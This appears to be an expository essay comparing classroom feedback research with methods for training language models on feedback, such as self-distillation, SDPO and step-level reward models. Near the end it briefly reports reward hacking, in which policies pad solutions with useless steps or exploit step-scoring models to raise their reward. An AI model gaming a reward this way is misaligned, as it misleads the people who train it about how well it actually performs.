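Inoculation prompting is a more serious candidate for a parallel. Rewarding models for the same behaviour changed them differently depending on whether they had been given permission for it, much as the same sentence affected Butler's pupils differently depending on whether a grade came with it. In both cases, the context of the feedback helps determine what the learner takes from it. Mueller and Dweck's account of praise is an even closer parallel, because it describes how a judgement of one performance becomes a judgement of the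 whole child.

But the outcomes differ. Pupils given self-level feedback in a classroom do worse on the task, solving fewer problems and ignoring advice. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, task behaviour hardly changed and the damage appeared outside the task. The proposed mechanisms also differ. In Feedback Intervention Theory, the harm comes from distraction and emotion when the pupil reads the feedback, while in a model it comes from a change to weights that many behaviours share. Li and Bates also could not reproduce the classroom finding that looks most like the model result, which concerns praise for intelligence.

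These are probably separate effects that resemble each other. Developers therefore have good evidence that the situation described in a training prompt affects how broadly a model generalises a rewarded behaviour, but not that removing praise from a critique will make a model more accurate.

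## Verdicts, correct answers and explanations

Comments about the task differ in how much information they give. The student who answered £48 to the shirt problem might get verification ("Wrong"), the correct answer (£50) or an explanation (£40 is 80% of the original price). Suppose her next problem asks for the original price of a coat that costs £60 after a 25% discount.

If she has read only "Wrong", she knows that her old method, which gives £75 here, is suspect, but she has no replacement. If she has read "£50", she can work backwards. She may see that £10 is 20% of £50 and find the right method. Or she may notice that £10 is 25% of £40, conclude that she should add five percentage points to the discount, and answer £78. The explanation leads more directly to £80, because with it she knows to treat £60 as 75% of the original price. But it also takes longer to read and gives her more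 to misunderstand, so only experiments can show which message teaches most.

### How much students learn from each kind

A 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested rude prompts) sorts feedback in almost exactly these terms. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a Technical University of Munich review for teachers, summarises it. The meta-analysis pooled 61 studies of tutoring programs, simulations, learning games and similar software, with 14,287 learners. Feedback raised achievement by an average of g = 0.44 compared with the same software without feedback. The measure g is d corrected for small samples.

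The table shows the separate averages from Clearing House Unterricht's overview of the results alongside those from Wisniewski and colleagues, who sorted part of their larger collection in a similar way.

| Meta-analysis | Kind of feedback | Average effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Verification | 0.23 | 7 studies |
| Cai and colleagues | Correct answer | 0.36 | 12 studies |
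| Cai and colleagues | Explanation | 0.69 | 14 studies |
| Cai and colleagues | Hints and demonstrations | 0.39 | 7 studies |
| Cai and colleagues | Prompts to monitor one's own learning | 0.52 | 7 studies |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Reward or punishment | 0.24 | 39 effects |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Corrective | 0.46 | 238 effects |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | High-information | 0.99 | 42 effects |

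Both sets of averages rise with the amount of information, but their categories differ. Cai and colleagues' average of 0.69 is for explanations, which give the correct answer and a detailed account of why an answer is right or wrong. Hints also count as elaborated feedback, and they were only slightly more effective than the correct answer alone.

Wisniewski and colleagues' corrective category mixes verdicts with correct answers and sometimes includes a demonstration of the skill. High-information feedback had to contain all this and also information about self-regulation, drawn from monitoring students' attention, emotions or motivation while they learned. The average effect of 0.99 is therefore for feedback that contained more than an explanation of one mistake, and a sentence about percentages should not be expected to have the same effect.

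These averages also don't prove that the extra information caused the extra learning, because the studies may differ in other ways, as with the averages for praise. Researchers who write detailed explanations may also teach for longer or set tests that stick closer to the lesson. Wisniewski and colleagues relied on article abstracts to identify the kind of feedback, and they could classify only 319 of their effects. Even within a single category, between 69% and 81% of the variation between results was not due to chance.

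Comparing different messages within the same study avoids most of these problems, and Cai and colleagues pooled such direct comparisons separately. Correct answers beat verdicts by 0.69, and explanations beat hints by 0.37. The table shows the same order but different sizes. Subtracting its average for verdicts from its average for correct answers gives an advantage of only 0.13. Clearing House Unterricht cautions that some of the direct comparisons rest on few studies.

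However, across the 116 digital interventions that averaged 0.41, the simplest feedback had the largest effect (0.64), and correct answers with explanations had the smallest (0.21). Long messages may overload learners, but the choice of control group could also produce this result. The interventions averaged 0.61 against groups that received no feedback and 0.27 against groups that received some. If researchers tend to compare verdicts with no feedback and explanations with verdicts, explanations will show smaller effects because their control groups also received feedback.

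A network meta-analysis can allow for this, because it combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. If some studies compare explanations with verdicts and others compare verdicts with silence, their results can be combined to estimate how explanations compare with silence. *The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning* used this method on 46 studies and found significant benefits from explanations and worked examples but not from hints. For students with little prior knowledge, only explanations had a significant benefit. This fits the shirt problem, where the hint "check which price the discount applies to" is useful mainly to someone who already partly understands percentages.

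There is fairly good evidence that students learn more from an explanation than from a verdict, but no reliable figure for how much more.

### How much information a label can hold

A rater's label that picks one of N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits of information, and it reaches that limit when all the possibilities are equally likely. A choice between two responses therefore carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A rater who ranks four responses picks one of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, which carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The same ranking yields six pairwise comparisons, but together they carry less than six bits because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, the ranking already implies that A beats C.

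A label carries less information the more predictable it is. If a reward model already gives response A a 73% chance of winning, the rater's choice carries 0.84 bits on average, and at 95% it carries only 0.29. The loss is greatest for verdicts on very hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, each "right" or "wrong" carries about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong".

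A written comment can carry far more information. Just naming which of eight steps contains the first mistake can carry 3 bits, and the comment can also describe the mistake and how to correct it. But bits measure how many different messages someone could have sent, not how useful the message is, so an irrelevant remark can carry as many bits as a helpful explanation.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links the low information in comparisons to causal confusion, in which the reward model credits the wrong feature of a response. If the correct responses in a set of comparisons also happen to be the longer ones, the labels fit "prefer correct answers" and "prefer long answers" equally well. A rater's comment such as "B took 20% of the wrong price" would show that the preference was about correctness. Comparisons remain popular partly because people find them easier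 to give than ratings.

According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), feedback given in language can convey much more per evaluation and so reduce ambiguity, but reward models have trouble capturing it because people write imprecisely and usage varies between cultures. Several research groups have since used comments in training without first reducing them to a score.

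### From a comment to a change in the weights

A comment placed in the prompt can improve the model's next answer but has no lasting effect. Self-distillation builds on this and makes the improvement last by training the model to make the same predictions without the comment as it makes with it.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, studied what they call reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), where a critic comments on a model's answers during training but not afterwards. They found that the obvious approach, rewarding the model's answers both before and after it sees a critique, mostly improved the second answer. The model got better at using critiques, which is little help to a user who wants a good answer the first time.

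Their first method, a form of self-distillation, targets the first answer.

1. The policy answers a question, and a critic comments on the answer.
2. With the question, the answer and the comment in its prompt, the policy writes a revised answer.
3. A program or a judge model scores the revised answer.
4. Training makes the revised answer more likely, or less likely if it scored badly, in response to the original question alone.

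In symbols, with x₀ for the original question, y₀ for a first answer, y₁ for a revised one and R for the score, the update follows

(R(y₁) − average R(y₀)) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

π(y₁ | x₀) is the probability that the policy would give the revised answer without seeing any comment, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The bracket sets how far to move and whether to reverse the direction.

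The average subtracted inside the bracket affects whether the model learns from the comments. Suppose the policy gets one of four attempts at the shirt problem right, then gets all four right after the comments. GRPO would usually subtract the average score of the revised answers, which is 1. Every bracket would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the comments even though every revised answer was correct. Subtracting the average score of the first answers, which is 0.25, instead gives each revised answer a weight of 0.75.

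This update is, strictly speaking, biased because the revised answers come from a policy that has seen a comment. An exact correction would weight each answer by how much less likely it was without the comment. Each weight is a product over every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer, so the weights vary widely when answers are long. Song and colleagues left them out, which made training more stable and the final scores higher.

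Their second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Given the shirt problem and the answer £48, the model learns to assign higher probability to the critic's words, using the same kind of loss as in its original training on text. No step teaches the model a corrected answer, so it is less obvious why first answers should improve. Song and colleagues argue that rewards are almost useless when nearly every attempt fails. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get a usable signal, but every failed attempt comes with a critique. To predict what is wrong with £48, the model has to develop internal features that distinguish the sale price from the original price, and those features can then help it answer.

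### What critiques added in RLTF

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. A Qwen model from Alibaba with 235 billion weights wrote the critiques. The table shows scores for the trained model's first answers, with no critique in the prompt. Scores are the fraction correct, except for story writing, which is scored out of 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
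|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

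In Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, both methods scored more than twice as high as ordinary GRPO. Critiques helped the model get out of dead ends such as declaring every problem unsolvable. Two-attempt GRPO usually does little for first answers, but it nearly solved Binary Matrix, a puzzle on grids of zeros and ones, without either new method.

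The gains in mathematics were much smaller, between two and eight percentage points over single-attempt GRPO. Song and colleagues point out that the puzzle tests used the same kind of problem as training, while the mathematics tests came from a different source than the training problems. The large gains on the puzzles may therefore reflect faster learning of a narrow task more than better reasoning.

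None of this isolates the effect of the message, because the new methods differ from GRPO in other ways. Song and colleagues isolated it in a further experiment on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics. They kept the self-distillation method but replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. The model still had a second attempt and the same rewards, but it learned less than with critiques, on both first and second answers. The experiment resembles a classroom comparison of verification with elaborated feedback, and it has the same result.

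The message made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves when the researchers used two-attempt GRPO without self-distillation, because that method has no step that carries the content of a critique over to the first answer.

The critic was also about thirty times the size of the learner, so its critiques, unlike a verdict, could pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacked. The experiment shows that informative messages help when the critic is more capable than the learner, as is usually the case when a teacher explains something to a child. It doesn't show how much such messages would help if critic and learner were equally capable.

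### Marking every token with SDPO

A model can also learn from a comment without writing a revised answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO. The policy answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run. The same model then calculates, with the feedback in its prompt, how likely each token of the original answer would have been. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the self-teacher. Training moves the policy's predictions towards the self-teacher's by minimising

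loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The loss adds up the distances between the two sets of next-token predictions at every position. "Stopgrad" means that training treats the self-teacher as fixed. Otherwise the two could also come together by having the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

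The difference from GRPO is clearest in the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a token. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In SDPO, each candidate token v at each position has its own:

advantage = log [ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Suppose the model wrote "20% of £40 is £8, so the original price was £48", and the feedback is "The shop took 20% off the original price." After "20% of", the policy gives "£40" a probability of 0.6 without the feedback and 0.1 with it, so the advantage of "£40" is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. The probability of "the", as in "20% of the original price", rises from 0.1 to 0.5, giving it an advantage of about +1.6. The word "is" has the same probability either way, so its advantage is 0. GRPO would have given every word, including "is", the same negative advantage.

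In one example from the paper, Qwen3-8B wrote a short function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The feedback contained no corrected code, but the probabilities changed most in the part of the code that set the end of the range.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. They also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was a score. For these tasks, SDPO used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones and averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

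Some of SDPO's gain over GRPO comes from judging tokens separately and some from the feedback itself. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's per-token advantages into one number per answer, accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's.

They also varied the kind of feedback, in a rough parallel to the classroom comparison. After 60 training steps, error messages alone gave 39.9%, one of the model's own correct solutions gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. Error messages alone were thus no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% in the main experiment, although the runs differed in length. The large gain required showing the model both where a program failed and what a working one looks like.

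The method also depends on the model interpreting the feedback correctly. SDPO outperformed GRPO by a large margin with the bigger Qwen3 models and slightly with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model. If a weak model misinterprets an error message, it will mark the wrong tokens, and training will reinforce the misinterpretation.

A better-informed self-teacher does not guarantee a better policy either. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that a step on SDPO's loss can lower the average reward even when the self-teacher scores higher than the policy. For example, a policy might choose among three responses with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. It gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, for an average reward of 0.40. The self-teacher, which sees the feedback,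 gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48, for an average of 0.51. Because the self-teacher almost never gives the middle response, a small idealised step towards it takes probability away from that response, giving about a third of it to the best response and two thirds to the worst. The probability that moves earned an average reward of 0.5 before the step and earns about 0.33 after it, so the policy's average reward falls.

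Agrawal and colleagues also showed that SDPO can fail to attribute a later problem to the early decision that caused it, because it compares the two sets of predictions one position at a time. These proofs show that the failures are possible, but not how often they happen. SDPO did raise scores on its original tests, although *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites several later studies in which self-distillation made reasoning models worse.

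### A reference solution against a critique

The closest match to the classroom comparison is an experiment by Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems in three ways. One version received only a reward for a correct final answer, through GRPO. The other two used self-distillation, one with a reference solution in the self-teacher's prompt and the other with a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt. They tested each version on 30 new problems, with 12 attempts at each.

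| Feedback | Average accuracy over 12 attempts (Avg@12) | Problems where the most common answer was right | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The binary reward is verification feedback. The reference solution contains working as well as the answer, so it is closer to a worked example than to correct-answer feedback. Unlike the critique, it is not based on what the model wrote. The critic, a larger model called QwQ-32B, was instructed to copy the correct steps word for word, replace the first wrong step with a right one, and continue from there in the same notation.

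A reference solution can do harm even when the model's own answer is correct. Suppose the policy solves the shirt problem by writing "Let p be the original price. Then 0.8p = 40, so p = 50." The reference solution reads "£40 is four fifths of the price, so one fifth is £10 and the whole is £50." Both solutions are correct, but with the reference in its prompt, the self-teacher gives more probability to a solution that starts with "£40", and the probability of "Let" might fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

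For the version of KL that Kara and Ersoy used, the push on each candidate token is proportional to the self-teacher's probability minus the policy's (see Robert and Qader's 2026 review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). The push on "Let" is therefore proportional to −0.3. Training discourages a correct opening because its wording differs from the reference, and does the same at "p", at "0.8p" and through the rest of the solution. When Kara and Ersoy plotted the advantages for a fully correct attempt, the values were negative across nearly the whole text. If an attempt contains a real mistake, the penalty for it is hard to distinguish from these penalties for style.

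The critique avoids the problem by repeating the model's own correct steps. The self-teacher's prompt already contains "Let p be the original price", so it gives those words a higher probability than before, and training reinforces them. The probability drops only at the mistake, where the critique departs from the attempt.

It mattered a great deal how much of the attempt the critique quoted. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the self-teacher shifted towards other wordings, and the advantages on the correct steps became negative. When the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the advantages were mostly positive, so training would have reinforced the error. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is a copying mechanism that earlier researchers found inside language models. When a passage from the prompt begins to recur, the mechanism raises the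 probability that it will continue as it did before, whether or not the prompt goes on to correct it. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, adding the model's original attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, which is consistent with this explanation.

A human student would react differently to all three messages. She can take "This step is correct" as approval of the step, and she can read her own mistake next to its correction without becoming more likely to repeat it. The critique's advantage over the reference solution therefore resembles the advantage of explanations in classrooms, but it seems to have an at least partly different cause.

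The size of that advantage is uncertain. With 30 problems and 12 attempts each, the percentages correspond to 71, 110 and 129 correct answers out of 360. The 19-answer difference between the reference solution and the critique could come from two problems that only one version of the model could solve. Robert and Qader warn that on a test of 30 questions, a single changed result moves the score by more than three points. Averaging over 12 attempts removes some of the noise, but the comparison still rests on only 30 problems.

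Kara and Ersoy also chose the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training) separately for each score, using the same problems on which they report results. This favours whichever method fluctuates most. The critique's best average was 16 points above GRPO's best, but by the end of training the gap between self-distillation and GRPO was only about 8 points. The critic also saw the reference solution before writing, so the experiment does not show that a critic without an answer key would do as well. The lead that both written forms have over the binary reward is more convincing than the critique's five-point lead over the reference solution. All these results come from one small model and one collection of problems.

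None of these versions received a bare answer like "£50". *DOPD* (2026) compares five kinds of information, including a bare answer, but with a stronger model teaching a weaker one. Robert and Qader report in their review that the student model scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, when its teacher had no extra information. It scored 59.5 when the teacher was given the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher was given an outline of the steps without the detailed working. They also report that in self-distillation, the final answer alone leaves the model performing about as well as before.

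This differs from the classroom, where correct answers helped more than verdicts. A student who reads "£50" can try methods until one produces it. In distillation, the teacher model only predicts the next token, and if it already has the answer, it can predict well without the reasoning that the student model needs to learn. *DOPD* attributes the drop to such shortcuts.

### Who supplied the feedback

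Models or automatic checks supplied all of these comments. Such feedback is cheap and always has the same format, but human critiques may be shorter, less consistent and sometimes wrong.

People may also notice things that models miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) examined cases where a model could not fix its response until it received outside feedback. A strong judge model compared the revisions made with and without that feedback. In experiments on naturally occurring feedback, the judge preferred the response that had solved the problem in only 34% to 54% of cases, no better than chance. A critic with the same blind spot would not have mentioned the problem, however well it explained others.

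## How specific feedback should be, and whether its gains transfer

Explanations of the shirt problem can differ in how much work they leave the student. "Check which price the discount applies to" leaves her most of it, while "Divide £40 by 0.8" leaves only the arithmetic. The second comment will get her to £50 sooner. But when she has to find the original price of the coat that costs £60 after a 25% discount, she may divide by 0.8 again and answer £75 instead of £80.

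A teacher who saw only the shirt problem would think the second comment was better. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, argued that people who design training routinely make this mistake. They distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is a capability that lasts after the conditions of practice are removed. Feedback, encouragement and tiredness can all change performance temporarily without affecting learning. To measure learning, an experimenter has to let these temporary effects wear off and then test everyone under the same conditions, either on the practised task (a retention test) or on a new one (a transfer test).

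Practice that produces higher scores during training can produce lower scores later. In a 1978 experiment that Schmidt and Bjork describe, people studied invented names and took three short tests on each. When the tests on a name came one straight after another, people got about 95% right during study and 33% half an hour later. When tests on other names came in between, they got about 43% right during study and 41% later. Trainers seldom see the later score, and trainees' opinions are a poor guide to it. In a study of keyboard skills, people learned least from the practice schedule they liked best.

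### The guidance hypothesis

The idea that good feedback can hold back learning comes mainly from laboratory studies of movement. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments in which people practised a simple movement and were then told how far off they had been. More frequent and more precise feedback consistently improved accuracy during practice. Few experimenters also tested people later without feedback, and in some of those tests the people who had received less feedback during practice did better.

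The review gave rise to the guidance hypothesis. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, tested a version in which feedback helps when learners use it to reduce their errors and harms when they come to rely on it. A learner who is told her error after every attempt doesn't need to judge the attempt herself. She may therefore never learn what a good attempt feels like, and be unable to correct her errors once the feedback stops.

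Two early studies compared people who heard a report after every attempt with people who heard one after every tenth. Both groups received ten reports, so the first made 10 attempts and the second made 100. The second group's better memory for the movement could therefore have come from extra practice. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a project for the US Army, tested the effect of less frequent reports with equal practice. They had 48 students learn to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups each made 102 attempts, one with a report after every attempt and the other with a report after every third. Two days later, the group with fewer reports was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant.

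A second experiment, with 72 students and a target of 1,000 milliseconds, came out more clearly. After every 1, 5, 10 or 15 attempts, the students saw a graph of their times since the last graph. All of them eventually got the same information, but some had to wait for it. Average error during 140 practice attempts was 22 milliseconds for those who saw every result at once, and 32, 48 and 52 for the others. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed, with average errors running from about 26 milliseconds to about 51 and the longest summaries now giving the smallest errors. (One sentence of the report attaches the two figures to the wrong groups, but the abstract and the discussion agree on the direction.)

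The students who had seen every result drifted further off target as the delayed test went on, while those who had waited for 15 results got more accurate. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that waiting made these students practise estimating their own errors. They cite a 1978 study in which people who guessed their error before hearing it maintained their accuracy after the reports stopped, while people who had not guessed got worse. Their own first attempt to extend that result found no significant difference after ten minutes.

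Schmidt and Bjork also describe an experiment in which Winstein and Schmidt gave one group feedback on every attempt and gradually withdrew it from another, so that the second group got feedback on half its attempts overall. Both groups did about equally well in practice, but the second did better afterwards. It did better even on a test that included feedback on every attempt, so the first group did not do worse simply because it was unused to working without feedback. When Schooler and Anderson reduced feedback for people learning the programming language LISP, the learners did worse in practice but better on a later test, which suggests that the effect extends beyond tasks such as moving a slide.

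All this became standard textbook material, but the evidence for it is now weak. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reduced feedback either during practice or after it. They judged the studies far too small to detect effects of a plausible size. A pre-registered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, could calculate effects for only 37 studies because most articles left out necessary data. The benefit of less feedback was g = 0.06 soon after practice and 0.21 after about a day. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but one of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47).

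Individual experiments also conflict. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* found that people learning an unusual way of coordinating the joints of the arm retained it better after feedback on every attempt than after feedback on half. The paper notes that studies supporting the hypothesis that frequent feedback creates reliance have tended to use simple laboratory movements, while studies opposing it have tended to use harder tasks, such as a ski simulator. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* compared feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of attempts at a balance task, and only the 67% group improved. The paper counts this in favour of the hypothesis, but the support is thin, since only one group of four improved and a second balance task showed no difference. Frequent feedback may create reliance when the task is simple, but it would be rash to design anything on the assumption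 that it generally does.

### Specific advice and later independence

Shute defines the specificity of feedback as how much information a message contains. This is separate from frequency, since a coach can say "left foot" rarely or often. Shute notes that specific messages tend to direct the learner, while general ones leave the learner to work out the revision.

*Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning* (Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx, 2004) reports the experiment closest to this question. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the benefit did not last or transfer to a changed task. It also made people explore less while they practised. The researchers suggest that people given more and less specific feedback may have learned in different but equally useful ways.

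A follow-up the same year, *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning* (Goodman and Wood, 2004), found that more specific feedback helped people learn how to respond when things were going well but hindered them in learning how to respond when things were going badly. Part of the benefit came from what people got to practise. When detailed advice steers people to the right decision, they succeed often and have few chances to deal with failure.

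To study the thinking behind this, Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011) had 48 trainees talk aloud as they ran a simulated furniture factory. Trainees who received less specific feedback reasoned more deliberately and ran into more of the difficult parts of the task, and both affected what they could do afterwards. The mechanism that matters for the comparison with models is that detailed guidance removes errors and exploration, and people learn some things only from those.

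A school-like task gave a similar result. Shute describes a 1994 study by Phye and Sanders in which students solved verbal analogies and received either the correct answer or general advice. The correct answer was clearly better at helping students remember the practised material later, but the two kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on new analogies.

So specific feedback helps, but its gains may not transfer to new problems, which is a weaker claim than saying it does harm. Shute accordingly recommends specific and clear feedback as a general guideline, depending on the learner and whether the aim is retention or transfer. Vague comments frustrate students and leave them unsure how to respond. Shute treats length as a separate matter, since many learners ignore a message that is too long or complicated, and a long message can bury its main point. The evidence here is also uneven.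 One meta-analysis of 15 experiments found no relation between the amount of information in feedback and its effect.

### Labels on a part of the answer

Specific feedback to a model can either mark where an answer went wrong or supply what should have been there instead. Researchers tried marking only the errors some years before self-distillation made supplying corrections common.

In mathematics, specific feedback took the form of process supervision, which judges each step of a solution as well as its final result. Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared this with training on final answers alone, using school-level problems. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, and training on final answers needed much less labelling. But checking only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning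 that happens to reach it. Among solutions with the right final answer, 14.0% from the best earlier system contained faulty reasoning, compared with 3.4% from the study's best system. Reaching that lower rate required either step labels or a reward model that emulated them.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did this on a larger scale with harder problems. Their raters marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Step labels add little when a solution is correct, since every step is presumably fine, but when it is wrong they give the reward model the location of the error, which a verdict on the whole solution does not.

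The researchers trained a process reward model on the labels and an outcome reward model on final answers, then used each to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process model's choice was right 78.2% of the time and the outcome model's 72.4%. The gap was wider, at 72.9% to 63.8%, on 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, none of which could have been in the training data. The advantage of the more specific labels therefore transferred to new questions. But the researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy.

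Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea outside mathematics in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Raters read long answers to factual questions and highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent spans, sentences with wrong or unsupported facts, and any missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each group of errors and gave the reward at the end of each phrase or sentence, so a false third sentence lowered the score for that sentence rather than for the whole answer. The resulting policy did better than one trained on ordinary comparisons. Developers could also change the weight given to each reward model, for instance to get shorter or more complete answers. The experiments used a small model by today's standards.

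### Why step scores proved hard to use

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon began generating step labels automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model finish the solution several times from each step, and labelled the step by how often those attempts reached the right answer. These labels are noisy. After the wrong step "20% of £40 is £8", the model may correct the mistake and reach £50, so the wrong step gets a good label. A correct step can also get a bad label if a weak model makes an unrelated mistake later in the solution.

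Zhang and colleagues (2025), who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that reward models trained on such labels were worse at locating errors than models trained on labels from people or from a judge model. They eventually kept only the examples on which the automatic method and a judge model agreed.

A policy trained on step scores can also learn to raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reward is their sum, 2.0. Adding five true but useless steps ("£40 is less than £100") at 0.9 each raises the reward to 6.5, though the solution is still wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced collapses in training to this kind of sum. They replaced it with a score based on the worst step, which in this example stays at 0.2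 however many useless steps the policy adds.

In January 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, among the unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on training a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was right, and the policy exploited any model that scored steps. DeepSeek rewarded final answers instead. Other researchers continued to work on detailed feedback. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) derived scores for single tokens from a reward model trained only on final outcomes, and updated that model during training so that the policy could not exploit a fixed target.

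Step scores have remained more useful for checking and selecting solutions than as a reward. Some of the interest in them has moved to self-distillation. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method gives a signal for every token without a separate reward model. That signal is specific about both the place and the words it favours there.

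### Practised problems and new ones

None of the models in the last section had feedback in the prompt during testing, so in one respect they had already passed a retention test. But some had been trained on the problems in the test. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested SDPO on the same 131 programming problems, and during training they withheld only half of the checks that decide whether a program works. Its lead over GRPO on those problems is therefore little evidence of how it would do on programming problems it had never seen.

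In October 2026 Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment, using half the problems for training and the other half for testing. They trained each of three models four times, for 200 steps each time. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with withheld checks | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
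| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The results in the first column reproduce the original success. SDPO's programs worked, and passed checks that the model had never trained on. The model had learned how to solve those particular problems. It also produced fewer distinct programs per problem than GRPO. Even on practised problems, SDPO's lead depended partly on when the methods were compared. At 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues had compared them, SDPO was ahead with all three models. With both Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

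The test set has only about 65 problems, so each is worth about 1.5 points and the two Qwen losses may be close to zero. The gap between the methods is harder to dismiss because it appears with every model. Splitting the problems also halved the training set, which probably made memorising easier, but that can't explain similar losses elsewhere.

Adhinarta and colleagues found such losses in science. They trained Qwen3-8B in one of five fields at a time and then tested it in all five. Four fields used multiple-choice questions, in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and the fifth used tasks that call a software tool.

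| Field of training | Accuracy in that field before | After SDPO | After GRPO | Change in other fields, SDPO | Change in other fields, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

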